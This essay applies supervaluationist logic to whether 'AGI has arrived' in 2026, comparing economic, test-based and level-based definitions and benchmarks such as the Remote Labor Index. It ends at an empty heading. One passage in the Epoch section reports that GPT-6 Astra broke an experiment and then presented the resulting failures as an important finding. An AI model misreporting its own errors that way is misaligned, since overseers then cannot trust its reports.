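# Is "AGI has arrived" true? A supervaluationist reading of rival AGI definitions

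## How supervaluationism treats vague terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with intellectual abilities as broad as a person's, but people who use the term have never agreed on a precise definition. In September 2026, they disagreed about whether OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra showed that AGI had arrived, even though they were considering the same evidence.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote without qualification on the social network X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Three days earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as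 GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 test of how well a system copes with unfamiliar environments, published Astra's scores and said that it was not claiming AGI. One expert told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that she does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because "there is no sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" to judge it by. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, Fortune (2026) reports. Huang may well have one, but a motive cannot make the sentence true or false, and these people were not disagreeing about the scores.

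Supervaluationism is a theory of what makes sentences with vague words true. Bas van Fraassen devised the technique in 1966 for names that refer to nothing, as Varzi notes in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics* (2007), and Fine developed it into an account of vagueness in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). Very roughly, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Someone who applies this to "AGI has arrived", said at a stated date (the arrival sentence, for short), need not pick a winning definition first, but must find out whether the choice of definition affects whether the sentence is true.

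### Borderline cases and precisifications

A term is vague when it has borderline cases, things to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Not every hard case is borderline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can calculate his body mass index and, if she is still in doubt, consult a chart. He is a borderline case in the strict sense only if no possible inquiry could settle the matter, because her doubt is then about the word "obese" rather than about the boy.

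Reactions to Astra included both kinds of doubt. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that the evidence was not there yet, which sounds like a call for more tests. The complaint that AGI lacks a stable definition is different, because more tests would not resolve it. Supervaluationism deals only with the doubt that remains after all the results are in.

Fine illustrates this kind of doubt with an artificial word. A number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13, and the word has no further meaning. "14 is nice" is then neither true nor false. The word's meaning doesn't settle the matter, so there is no fact for anyone to be ignorant of. Fine holds that this kind of gap differs from others because speakers can close it with a linguistic decision that extends the word's meaning without changing it. They may count 14 as nice or not nice, but someone who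 counts 20 as not nice is using a different word.

A precisification is a way of making a vague term fully precise, so that it applies or fails to apply in every case. It is admissible if it respects the term's existing meaning, which requires keeping clear cases as they were and preserving the connections that speakers recognise between cases. Suppose "nice" is settled for every number except 13, 14 and 15, which leaves eight ways of completing it. If speakers also hold that any number above a nice number is nice, four of these are inadmissible, including any on which 13 is nice and 14 is not. The other four differ only in where the cut-off falls. A precisification of "AGI" on which a pocket calculator qualifies is also inadmissible, but people dispute which definitions of AGI meet the standard in harder cases.

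With these notions the definitions are short. Let K be the set of admissible precisifications, with at least one member. On each precisification in K every sentence is either true or false, by the ordinary rules of classical logic. For any sentence S:

- S is supertrue if and only if S is true on every precisification in K.
- S is superfalse if and only if S is false on every precisification in K.
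- S falls in the gap (it is "gappy") if and only if S is true on some precisification in K and false on another.

Supervaluationists then equate truth with supertruth and falsehood with superfalsehood, a step that some philosophers reject. Fine presents the idea behind this step as a rule against pedantry, under which nobody needs to ask which precise meaning a speaker had in mind if the sentence is true on all of them.

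### Three definitions and three systems

Suppose "AGI" had exactly three admissible precisifications, all invented here for illustration. On the jobs definition, a system is AGI if and only if it passes each of a hundred fixed job trials. The tests definition requires it to score above the median adult on each of twenty fixed mental tests. The games definition requires it to learn each of fifty new games at least as fast as the median adult.

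Three systems can serve as examples: a pocket calculator, a machine that does all human cognitive work, and an intermediate system that passes the job trials and the mental tests but learns new games slowly.

| | Pocket calculator | Middle system | Universal machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI on the jobs definition? | no | yes | yes |
| AGI on the tests definition? | no | yes | yes |
| AGI on the games definition? | no | no | yes |
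| "This is AGI" | superfalse | gap | supertrue |
| "This is not AGI" | supertrue | gap | superfalse |
| "This is AGI or it is not" | supertrue | supertrue | supertrue |

The upper half of the table lists facts about the systems, and each entry in the lower half follows from the facts above it in the same column. The choice of definition makes no difference for the calculator or the universal machine, but it does for the middle system. "This is AGI" is true of that system on the jobs and tests definitions and false on the games definition, so the sentence is gappy (neither true nor false). Its negation is gappy too, because it is false on the jobs and tests definitions and true on the games definition.

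"This is AGI or it is not" is supertrue of the middle system, although neither half is supertrue on its own. The first half is true on the jobs definition, the second is true on the games definition, and no definition makes both false. "This is AGI and it is not" is superfalse, because no definition makes both halves true. An optimist using the jobs definition and a sceptic using the games definition may each be right in their own sense of the word, but no single definition makes them both right.

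A system is in the gap if it meets some admissible definitions but not all, however many it meets. The middle system meets two of the three, but this does not make it two-thirds AGI or AGI by majority. A system that met ninety-nine out of a hundred would also be in the gap.

### Why a third truth value gives the wrong answer

A simpler alternative to supervaluationism gives every sentence one of three values, true, false or indefinite, and uses truth tables for "not", "and" and "or" that cover the extra value. Such a logic is truth-functional, which means that the value of a compound sentence depends only on the values of its parts.

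Try it on the middle system. "This is AGI" is indefinite, and so is "This is not AGI". Now compare two sentences that join indefinite halves with "or":

- "This is AGI or this is AGI."
- "This is AGI or it is not."

Suppose a system counts as AGI on some definitions but not on others. "This is AGI or this is AGI" amounts to "This is AGI", so it must be indefinite. "This is AGI or it is not" should be true, because any way of drawing the line puts the system on one side or the other. A truth table for "or" can't give both results, because each sentence joins two indefinite halves and the table has only one entry for that case. If the entry is "indefinite", "This is AGI or it is not" wrongly comes out indefinite. If the entry is "true", "This is AGI or this is AGI" wrongly comes out true. Supervaluationism gives both results because it evaluates the whole sentence on each definition before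 comparing the answers.

This adapts an argument of Fine's. His example is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "The blob is red" are both indefinite, but "The blob is pink and red" is false, since nothing can be both. If the blob is also a borderline case of "small", "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite, although its parts have the same values as those of the false sentence. This is because we can sharpen the words so that the blob is clearly pink and clearly small, but not so that it is clearly pink and clearly red. Fine calls a logical relation that holds among borderline cases in this way a penumbral connection.

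The most useful penumbral connection for AGI is that if a weaker system is AGI, so is a stronger one. Suppose the toy example also includes a clerk system that passes the job trials and fails everything else. It is a borderline case, like the middle system. "If the clerk system is AGI, so is the middle system" is supertrue, because the middle system meets every definition that the clerk system meets. The converse, "If the middle system is AGI, so is the clerk system", is false on the tests definition and so falls in the gap. Both conditionals have an indefinite "if" part and an indefinite "then" part, so any truth table would again give them the same value.

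Extra truth values do not help. On a common rule for degrees of truth, a conjunction has the value of its lower-valued conjunct. If "Donald is bald" and its negation both have the value 0.5, then "Donald is bald and he is not" also has the value 0.5, but one would want it to be false.

Fine's second argument is more abstract. He sets four conditions on any account of truth for vague sentences. Where the language is fully precise, the account must agree with classical logic (Fidelity). A sentence that is already true or false must stay so when speakers make the language more precise (Stability). It must be possible to make any partly precise stage of the language fully precise (Completeability), and to make any indefinite sentence more precise in a way that makes it true or in a way that makes it false (Resolution). He argues that only the supertruth account satisfies all four. The argument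 is as persuasive as the conditions, and Fine allows that a critic might object to Completeability, since it is not obvious that anyone grasps all the perfectly precise versions of a word like "red".

A supervaluationist keeps the law of excluded middle, "P or not P", but gives up bivalence, the principle that every sentence is either true or false. As a result, an "or" sentence can be true when neither half is. Fine defends this result by comparing it to ordinary ambiguity. Suppose John has gone to the river bank to fish. "John went to the bank or he did not" is true whether "bank" means a river bank or a money bank, but neither half is true on both meanings, and nobody thinks that this refutes excluded middle. The main rival accounts of vagueness are epistemicism, on which a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can know; degree theories, on which truth comes in degrees; and contextualism,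 on which the boundary moves with the context of use.

### "Definitely"

Supervaluationists add the operator "definitely" to the language so that speakers can talk about truth-value gaps. "Definitely P" is true when P is true on every admissible precisification, and false otherwise. P is borderline when neither "definitely P" nor "definitely not P" is true.

The position of "not" matters. "This is not definitely AGI" is true of the middle system because one definition excludes it, but "This is definitely not AGI" is false of it because two definitions include it. Both sentences are true of the pocket calculator. In ordinary English, "I don't believe it is AGI" can express either thought. The expert in Information Age, for example, gave the lack of a stable definition as her reason. Taken alone, that reason supports "not definitely AGI" but not "definitely not AGI", and it supports "not definitely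 not AGI" equally well. ARC Prize's statement that it was not claiming AGI is weaker still, since declining to claim something is different from denying it. Huang, by contrast, asserted the sentence outright. If truth is supertruth, he committed himself to its being definitely true, since, as Fine puts it, to assert a sentence is to assert that it is definitely so.

Once "definitely" is in the language, some familiar patterns of proof fail. Varzi lists four: conditional proof, contraposition, indirect proof and proof by cases. They fail if a valid argument is defined as one that never leads from supertrue premises to a conclusion that is not supertrue. By that standard, "This is AGI, so this is definitely AGI" is valid. Conditional proof would turn it into "If this is AGI, then it is definitely AGI", which is false of the middle system on the jobs definition, where the "if" part is true and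 the "then" part is not. Contraposition would turn it into "This is not definitely AGI, so this is not AGI", whose premise is supertrue of the middle system but whose conclusion is neither supertrue nor superfalse. Indirect proof fails on "This is AGI, but not definitely", which can never be supertrue and so entails a contradiction, yet its negation is not supertrue of the middle system. Proof by cases would lead from "AGI or not AGI" to "definitely AGI or definitely not AGI", which would rule out borderline cases. Rosanna Keefe's repair, which Varzi discusses, adds "definitely" to the results, so that if P entails Q, one may conclude "if definitely P, then Q". Varzi himself prefers to test arguments on one precisification at a time. All four patterns then survive, but the step from "This is AGI" to "This is definitely AGI" fails.

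The failure of contraposition matters most in practice. A critic who shows that a system fails to meet one admissible definition has shown that it is not definitely AGI, but it does not follow that the system is not AGI.

### Definitions that are themselves vague

Unlike the toy definitions, real definitions of AGI are not fully precise. The Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'AGI has arrived' with new OpenAI GPT-6* explains AGI as the point at which AI can perform intellectual tasks "on par with or beyond the capabilities of a human", but doesn't specify which human or how many of the tasks. Other definitions are vague in the same places, where they use "most" or "human-level". Such a definition is a partial sharpening. It settles some borderline cases but leaves others open, so it covers many precisifications.

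The same sentence can be true on some readings of its terms and false on others. Suppose "a human" could mean the median adult, the median professional or the best professional, and that there are also three readings of how much a system must be able to do. Suppose also that a system matches the median adult on 95% of intellectual tasks, the median professional on 80% and the best professional on 40%.

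| "A human" means | More than half of tasks | At least 90% of tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| the median adult | yes | yes | no |
| the median professional | yes | no | no |
| the best professional | no | no | no |

A definition's verdict is yes only if the system qualifies under every way of filling in the open terms, and no only if it fails under every one. The newspaper's wording fits all nine ways of filling them in. The system counts as AGI under three of them but not the other six, so the definition's verdict is divided.

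Fine's framework allows for definitions that are themselves vague. It includes partial specifications as well as complete ones, ordered by which extends which, and a sentence is true at a partial specification if and only if it is true at all the complete ones that extend it. Fine also shows that, under mild conditions, one can identify a partial specification with a set of complete ones. A vague definition of AGI is then the set of its precisifications. To decide whether a system is AGI on that definition, one supervaluates over that set alone, rather than over the precisifications of all the rival definitions.

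If the precisifications of all the admissible definitions together make up the admissible precisifications of "AGI", then "AGI has arrived" is supertrue when every definition's verdict is yes and superfalse when every verdict is no. Otherwise, the sentence falls in the gap. This happens when definitions disagree, or when even one has a divided verdict, meaning that the sentence is true on some of that definition's precisifications and false on others. Removing a definition can therefore close a gap but cannot open one, while adding a definition can open a gap but cannot close one.

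Vague wording does not guarantee a divided verdict, however. Sorensen (1988), in *Precisification by Means of Vague Predicates*, attacks the assumption that a definition inherits the vagueness of its parts. "Somewhat greater than 104" and "somewhat less than 106" are both vague, but exactly one integer satisfies both. He adds that Fine's version of supervaluationism allows for such cases. With AGI, the more ordinary possibility is that the system is so far from the borderline that the verdict is the same however the vague terms are made precise. A system that matched the median adult on 30% of tasks, and professionals on fewer, would get a "no" in all nine cells. One therefore has to check each definition against the system in question.

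"AGI" may be ambiguous, like "bank", rather than vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a test: a speaker can clear up an ambiguity by announcing which sense was meant, but nobody can make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" by announcement. By that test, "AGI" seems to be both ambiguous and vague. Speakers do announce which definition they favour, as if choosing among senses, but each definition has blurred edges, and rivals tend to object that the chosen one is not what the word means. Fine holds that the truth conditions have the same form in either case, covering all disambiguations or all precisifications, and that the difference is in how speakers grasp them. He compares ambiguity to several pictures laid on top of one another, and vagueness to a single unfinished picture with notes for its completion. Supervaluationists can therefore evaluate sentences about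 AGI without deciding whether the term is ambiguous or vague, provided each word keeps the same reading throughout a sentence. "AGI has arrived or it has not" is no longer guaranteed to be true if "AGI" is defined by jobs in the first half and by games in the second.

### What has arrived, and in what sense

In "AGI has arrived", the word "arrived" is vague too. It may mean that someone has built the system, that its maker has released it, or that many people use it. For Astra, these meanings give arrival dates that differ by days at least. OpenAI launched it to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and promised that paying ChatGPT subscribers would get it over the following days. The programmer Simon Willison copied the announcement onto his weblog that day and said he had not yet tried the model (Willison, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

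If "arrived" means "built", arrival comes before the launch. If it means "in wide use", arrival comes after the launch and has no sharp date.

"AGI" could also apply to a model by itself, a model together with the software around it, or several models together. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports different scores for the same model with two harnesses, the programs that present a task to a model and carry information from one step to the next. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets the model keep notes of its own choosing. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. If a precisification of "AGI" required 90% on this test, Astra would pass only with the second harness. Brockman told reporters he believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but said of Astra only that "it might be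 about this model", which leaves open whether his claim rests on more than one of OpenAI's models.

Three senses of "arrived" and three kinds of system make nine readings, or twenty-seven with the three toy definitions. Because of penumbral connections, two readings can settle the other seven for a given definition. A system in wide use must have been released, and a released system must have been built. If a model by itself is AGI, so is the model with its harness, as long as the harness does not make it worse, and so is any group of models that includes it. The arrival sentence is therefore true on all nine readings if a single bare model that meets the definition is already in wide use, and false on all nine if nobody has built even a combination of models that meets it. Otherwise, the answer depends on what the speaker meant, and The Next Web points out that Huang gave no definition.

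## Definitions by economic value

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A chess program clearly fails this definition, because chess is a very small part of the economy, and a machine that did every job better than the people who now hold it would clearly pass. For anything in between, nearly every word of the definition is open to interpretation, so it only partly sharpens "AGI" and is not a precisification.

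### What the Charter leaves open

| Wording | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| "most" | more than half of a list of tasks | more than half of the hours people work, or of the wages they earn |
| "economically valuable work" | work at a computer | all work, including physical work |
| "humans" | the median adult | people who do the work for a living |
| "highly autonomous" | a person checks and corrects the results | nobody steps in between the request and the finished work |
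| "outperform" | does the work better | does it better and at no greater cost |
| the present tense | could do the work if employers used it | already does the work |

People who restate the definition often settle some of these questions without comment. Fortune (2025) defined AGI as performing most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" at least as well as a human, which leaves out physical work and requires only that the system match human performance. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, also accept work "at or above human level". They emphasise measurable performance rather than autonomy, and separate what a system can do from whether anyone has deployed it. Such choices can matter a great deal. In a survey of AI researchers cited in the RAND report, the median date for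 machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

A system that did no physical work might still do "most" work by hours. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimates in *What work can robots do?* (2026) that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, and that the tasks robots can do take up 34% of working hours. If the three-quarters is also a share of hours, physical tasks take up about 45% of working time and everything else about 55%. The system would then have to outperform people at about nine-tenths of the non-physical work to cover more than half of all hours.

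### A worked example

Suppose a small economy contains four kinds of work, and a system outperforms people at only one of them. The figures are invented.

| Kind of work | Tasks | Hours a week | Wages a week | Does the system outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine desk work | 60 | 350 | $9,000 | yes |
| Expert desk work | 10 | 250 | $15,000 | no |
| Paid physical work | 30 | 400 | $8,000 | no |
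| Unpaid housework and care | 15 | 500 | $0 | no |

"Work" could cover desk work alone, all paid work, or unpaid work as well, since housework and care also have economic value. "Most" could mean more than half of the tasks, the hours or the wages. The next table gives the system's share for each combination of these meanings.

| "Work" means | Share of tasks | Share of hours | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
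| desk work | 86%: yes | 58%: yes | 38%: no |
| all paid work | 60%: yes | 35%: no | 28%: no |
| paid and unpaid work | 52%: yes | 23%: no | 28%: no |

The system is AGI on every reading that measures "most" by tasks, but on none that measures it by wages. If "most" is measured by hours, the answer depends on what "work" means. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether the system is AGI, even though everybody in this economy could agree on exactly what the system can do.

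The number of tasks a system can do also depends on who wrote the list. Someone who splits "keep the accounts" into ten smaller tasks adds nine to the system's score without changing the system or the economy. Measuring by hours or wages avoids this problem, but the two measures can give different results, because the system in the example is good at time-consuming, low-paid work.

### A stricter relative

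The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about future events, needed a definition that forecasters could bet on, and so it settled many of these questions explicitly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two criteria:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, going by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that these professionals perform.
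- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

A system fails this test if it falls short in even one desk occupation, which makes the definition much harder to meet than the Charter's in most respects. However, the definition covers only non-physical tasks. A system could therefore meet the institute's definition and still fail the Charter's on a reading that includes physical work, if physical work made up more than half of all economically valuable work.

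Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that such a system exists. The experts' median answer was 80%. If it does happen, their median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting, also gave a median probability of 80%, with a median year of 2047. Because the dates assume that the event happens, the experts' implied chance of AGI by 2050 is below 50%. Multiplying their medians gives roughly 40%, but this is only an approximation because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

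Some evidence suggests that these panellists underestimate the pace of progress. In the same survey, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best model would be able to complete software tasks that take a human up to 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed. But this is only one measure of software work, and the definition covers every desk occupation.

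### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the meaning of "AGI". OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft, its main investor, became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The contract's definition, as quoted in *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), matches the Charter's almost word for word, but has "a highly autonomous system" where the Charter has "systems". The difference could matter if several models together did most work but none did alone.

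Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that, under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Fortune reported that OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

A later agreement, from 2023, contained a more concrete test. The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this test as an addition to the requirement that the systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

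A profit threshold is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it is an odd test of intelligence. If two companies owned identical models, the one with no competitors might make $100 billion while the one with ten made nothing. The reported wording also requires the "ability" to generate the profits, so people could dispute whether a system that has not yet earned the money qualifies.

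On 28 October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. Under the new agreement, as OpenAI (2025) described it, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI that OpenAI made. Several things then depended on the panel or on AGI:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until verification or through 2030, whichever came first.
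- Microsoft would remain the exclusive cloud provider for access to OpenAI's models through its programming interface until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to the models and products themselves no longer ended with AGI and instead ran through 2032. OpenAI's announcement did not name the panel's members or state the criteria they would apply. The Decoder points out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" only that August. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026).

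Two months later, most of what depended on them was gone. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could now serve all its products through any cloud provider. Willison and The Verge both conclude that the AGI clause is dead, which seems right for the payments and the cloud business. But the announcement mentions neither AGI nor the research methods, so it doesn't establish that the companies have deleted every provision that used the term. Still, the revenue share did not depend on whether OpenAI's president was right when he said in September that he believed the company had reached AGI.

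### Tests on paid work

The Remote Labor Index is the most direct test of whether AI systems can replace people at paid work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, built it from projects that freelancers on the marketplace Upwork had completed. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the developers collected 550 projects and kept 240, in fields such as architecture, graphic design, video, data analysis and web development. Each project includes a written brief, the input files, the freelancer's finished work, and the time and price the freelancer reported. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

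An AI agent receives the brief and the files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether it is of "a quality a paying client would actually accept", in the words of the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Matching the professional is a slightly lower standard than the Charter's "outperform", although an agent that did so in a tenth of the time would outperform them on speed.

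When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #76*). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 8.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The evaluators had assessed Fable 5 on only 218 of the projects when the US government restricted access to it, but it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the others. These results predate Astra. At the earlier rate of improvement, a newer model might do considerably better, but it would have to triple Fable 5's score to approach half.

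The human evaluators were necessary. The AI judges that the team tried instead ranked the models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score it deserved. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model was flawed. An evaluator can discover the flaw only by opening the 3D model in the right software, which current agents do badly.

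Passing this test is good evidence that an agent can substitute for the freelancer, because the client could have had equally good work without them. Failing it is weaker evidence that the freelancer's income is safe. If an agent fails every project but produces drafts that a designer can repair in half the usual time, clients may still need fewer designers. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 fields and leaves out physical labour and anything that involves dealing with the client, which limits what it can show about work in general. Since dealing with clients is part of the job, the scores may overstate how much of a freelancer's work an agent can take over. But many of the projects require 3D models, video or technical drawings, so the scores may understate what agents can do in an office where most of the work is text.

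The index also contains a real example of how "most" depends on whether work is counted by projects or by hours. The mean project took 28.9 hours, far more than the median of 11.5, because a few projects were very long. An agent that completed only the shorter half of the projects would have done at most about a fifth of the work by hours.

The research institute Epoch AI tested Astra and five other leading models on its own staff's regular work (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It gave them tasks in five categories, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it would apply to an employee. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came first, each meeting 65% of a task's requirements on average. A task is fit to hand over only when all its requirements are met, so this score does not show success at most of the work. According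 to Hong and colleagues, a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

Astra's mistakes were not all small. In a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. To catch that error, a person would need to understand the experiment about as well as someone who could have run it.

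The finding that the models failed every task has two limitations. Epoch is a small organisation whose work resembles few other people's. The finding also covers only the tasks that remained after Hong and colleagues removed one, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could now do it acceptably on most first attempts. Epoch has partly automated that task.

### Is economic value the wrong thing to measure?

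A common objection to all these definitions is that whether machines replace workers depends on prices, laws and tastes, while intelligence is a property of the machine. For example, Anthropic finds that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive with people for just 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Regulation and people's preferences may slow adoption further. If a definition required machines to be doing the work already, the date of AGI would depend partly on the price of robots.

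The Forecasting Research Institute's cost limit has the same consequence. A system that costs six times as much as human labour does not count as AGI. If wages then rise by a fifth, the same system costs five times as much as human labour and counts as AGI.

People who favour economic definitions can reply that AGI's arrival matters because of its effect on work. A system that could do any job, but at a million dollars an hour, would leave nearly everyone's life unchanged, so a definition that counted it as AGI would not address what workers and governments want to know. This is a good reason to track costs and adoption, but a weaker reason to build them into the meaning of "AGI". Health officials need to know both whether a vaccine prevents a disease and how many people receive it, but these are separate questions, even though the vaccine's importance depends on the number of people who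 receive it.

Much of the objection does not apply to the Charter, which requires systems to outperform humans, something an expensive machine can do. "Economically valuable" can just specify which tasks to test. The objection still has some force if "most" refers to wages, because prices then determine how much each task counts. In the invented economy above, suppose that employers adopt the system and the wages for routine desk work fall from $9,000 to $3,000 a week. The system's share of desk work, measured by wages, then drops from 38% to 17%, so its success would move it further from being AGI. Anyone who prefers this reading therefore needs to fix the wages at some date before the machines arrived, which the Charter does not do.

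### The verdict in late 2026

"AGI has arrived" is false under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which requires a system to outperform excellent professionals in every desk occupation. The best models of 2026 still fall short of ordinary professionals in graphic design and research.

Under the profit test, AGI has not arrived if the test requires money already earned. When The Information reported the test, OpenAI was making a loss and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If the test requires only the ability to earn the money, whether AGI has arrived is an open question, and no published criteria would settle it.

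Whether AGI has arrived under the Charter's definition depends on how the definition is read, though the case for "no" is stronger. The evidence points clearly to no on readings that compare machines with people who do the work for a living and that require finished work without corrections. Fable 5 failed more than four-fifths of the freelance projects it attempted, and Astra's work for Epoch would have gone back for revision. The answer is also no on readings that require employers to have already handed over most work. But the arrival sentence is probably true if "most" means most items on a long list of desk tasks, "humans" means the median adult, and a person may check the results. A randomly chosen adult would probably do much worse than Astra at Epoch's coding and data analysis, and at most other skilled desk work, though none of the tests above measured this. The case for "yes" therefore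 depends heavily on comparing the machine with people who have never learned the job.

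## Definitions by breadth and level of ability

Some AI researchers define AGI by borrowing an approach from psychologists, who compare people by testing memory, reasoning, vocabulary and other mental abilities. On their definitions, a system is AGI if it has enough human abilities and is good enough at each. The researchers disagree about how many abilities are enough, how good is good enough, and which people to use for comparison.

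### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Researchers at Google DeepMind presented the best-known definition of this kind in 2023. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper usually called "Levels of AGI", reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition of AGI should:

- concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so that consciousness is not required;
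- cover both generality and performance;
- include mental tasks but not physical ones, and also "metacognitive" tasks such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help;
- require the ability to do the tasks, whether or not anyone has deployed the system;
- use realistic tasks that people value, for social or artistic reasons as well as economic ones;
- mark stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

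These principles exclude physical work and do not require employers to have adopted the system. OpenAI's Charter leaves both points open.

Morris and colleagues classify AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that level. They divide performance into five levels above "No AI", but divide generality only into narrow and general.

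| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a 1970s language program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | not yet achieved |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | the image generator DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
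| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | the chess computer Deep Blue | not yet achieved |
| 5. Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | not yet achieved |

From level 2 upwards, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill. To be Competent at writing English, a system must match the median adult who is literate and fluent in English. A system such as AlphaFold can reach the top of the performance scale without being AGI, because it does only one thing.

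A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, though it may do better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and tasks that required factual accuracy. They therefore classed the chatbots as "Emerging AGI". In their September 2025 revision of the paper, they renamed level 4, previously "Virtuoso", but kept the 2023 examples and still listed Competent AGI as "not yet achieved".

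Even level 1 is called "Emerging AGI", so someone could say that AGI arrived with ChatGPT. Morris and colleagues, however, consider Competent AGI the best match for many earlier uses of the term, including the definition popularised by Shane Legg, a co-author of the paper, of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. They match Emerging AGI to the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who had argued that the models of 2023 were already AGI because they were so general. They place the definition in OpenAI's Charter much higher, at Exceptional AGI. That is a demanding reading, because a system could "outperform humans" at most work by beating the median worker without coming near the 99th percentile.

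Autonomy has its own scale of six levels: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but people choose which level to use. Someone might use a Competent AGI only to check spelling, for example. Separating autonomy from capability is another departure from the Charter, which includes "highly autonomous" in its definition of AGI.

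The framework is much less precise about generality than about performance. Morris and colleagues define a level by performance on "most" tasks, and suggest that, for practical purposes, testers could credit a system with a level if it passed the majority of a suitable benchmark. But they also expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. Elsewhere they write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not AGI at some level. A system that matched skilled adults on 70% of cognitive tasks would pass if a simple majority were enough, but fail if the required share were 95% or if ordinary tasks among the other 30% could disqualify it.

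Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the framework in 2025 for treating generality as all or nothing. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they proposed five levels of generality, the highest of which covers all human cognitive tasks. Their scale makes it easier to describe a system that is broad but incomplete, though it doesn't determine which level should be called "AGI".

### DeepMind's newer framework

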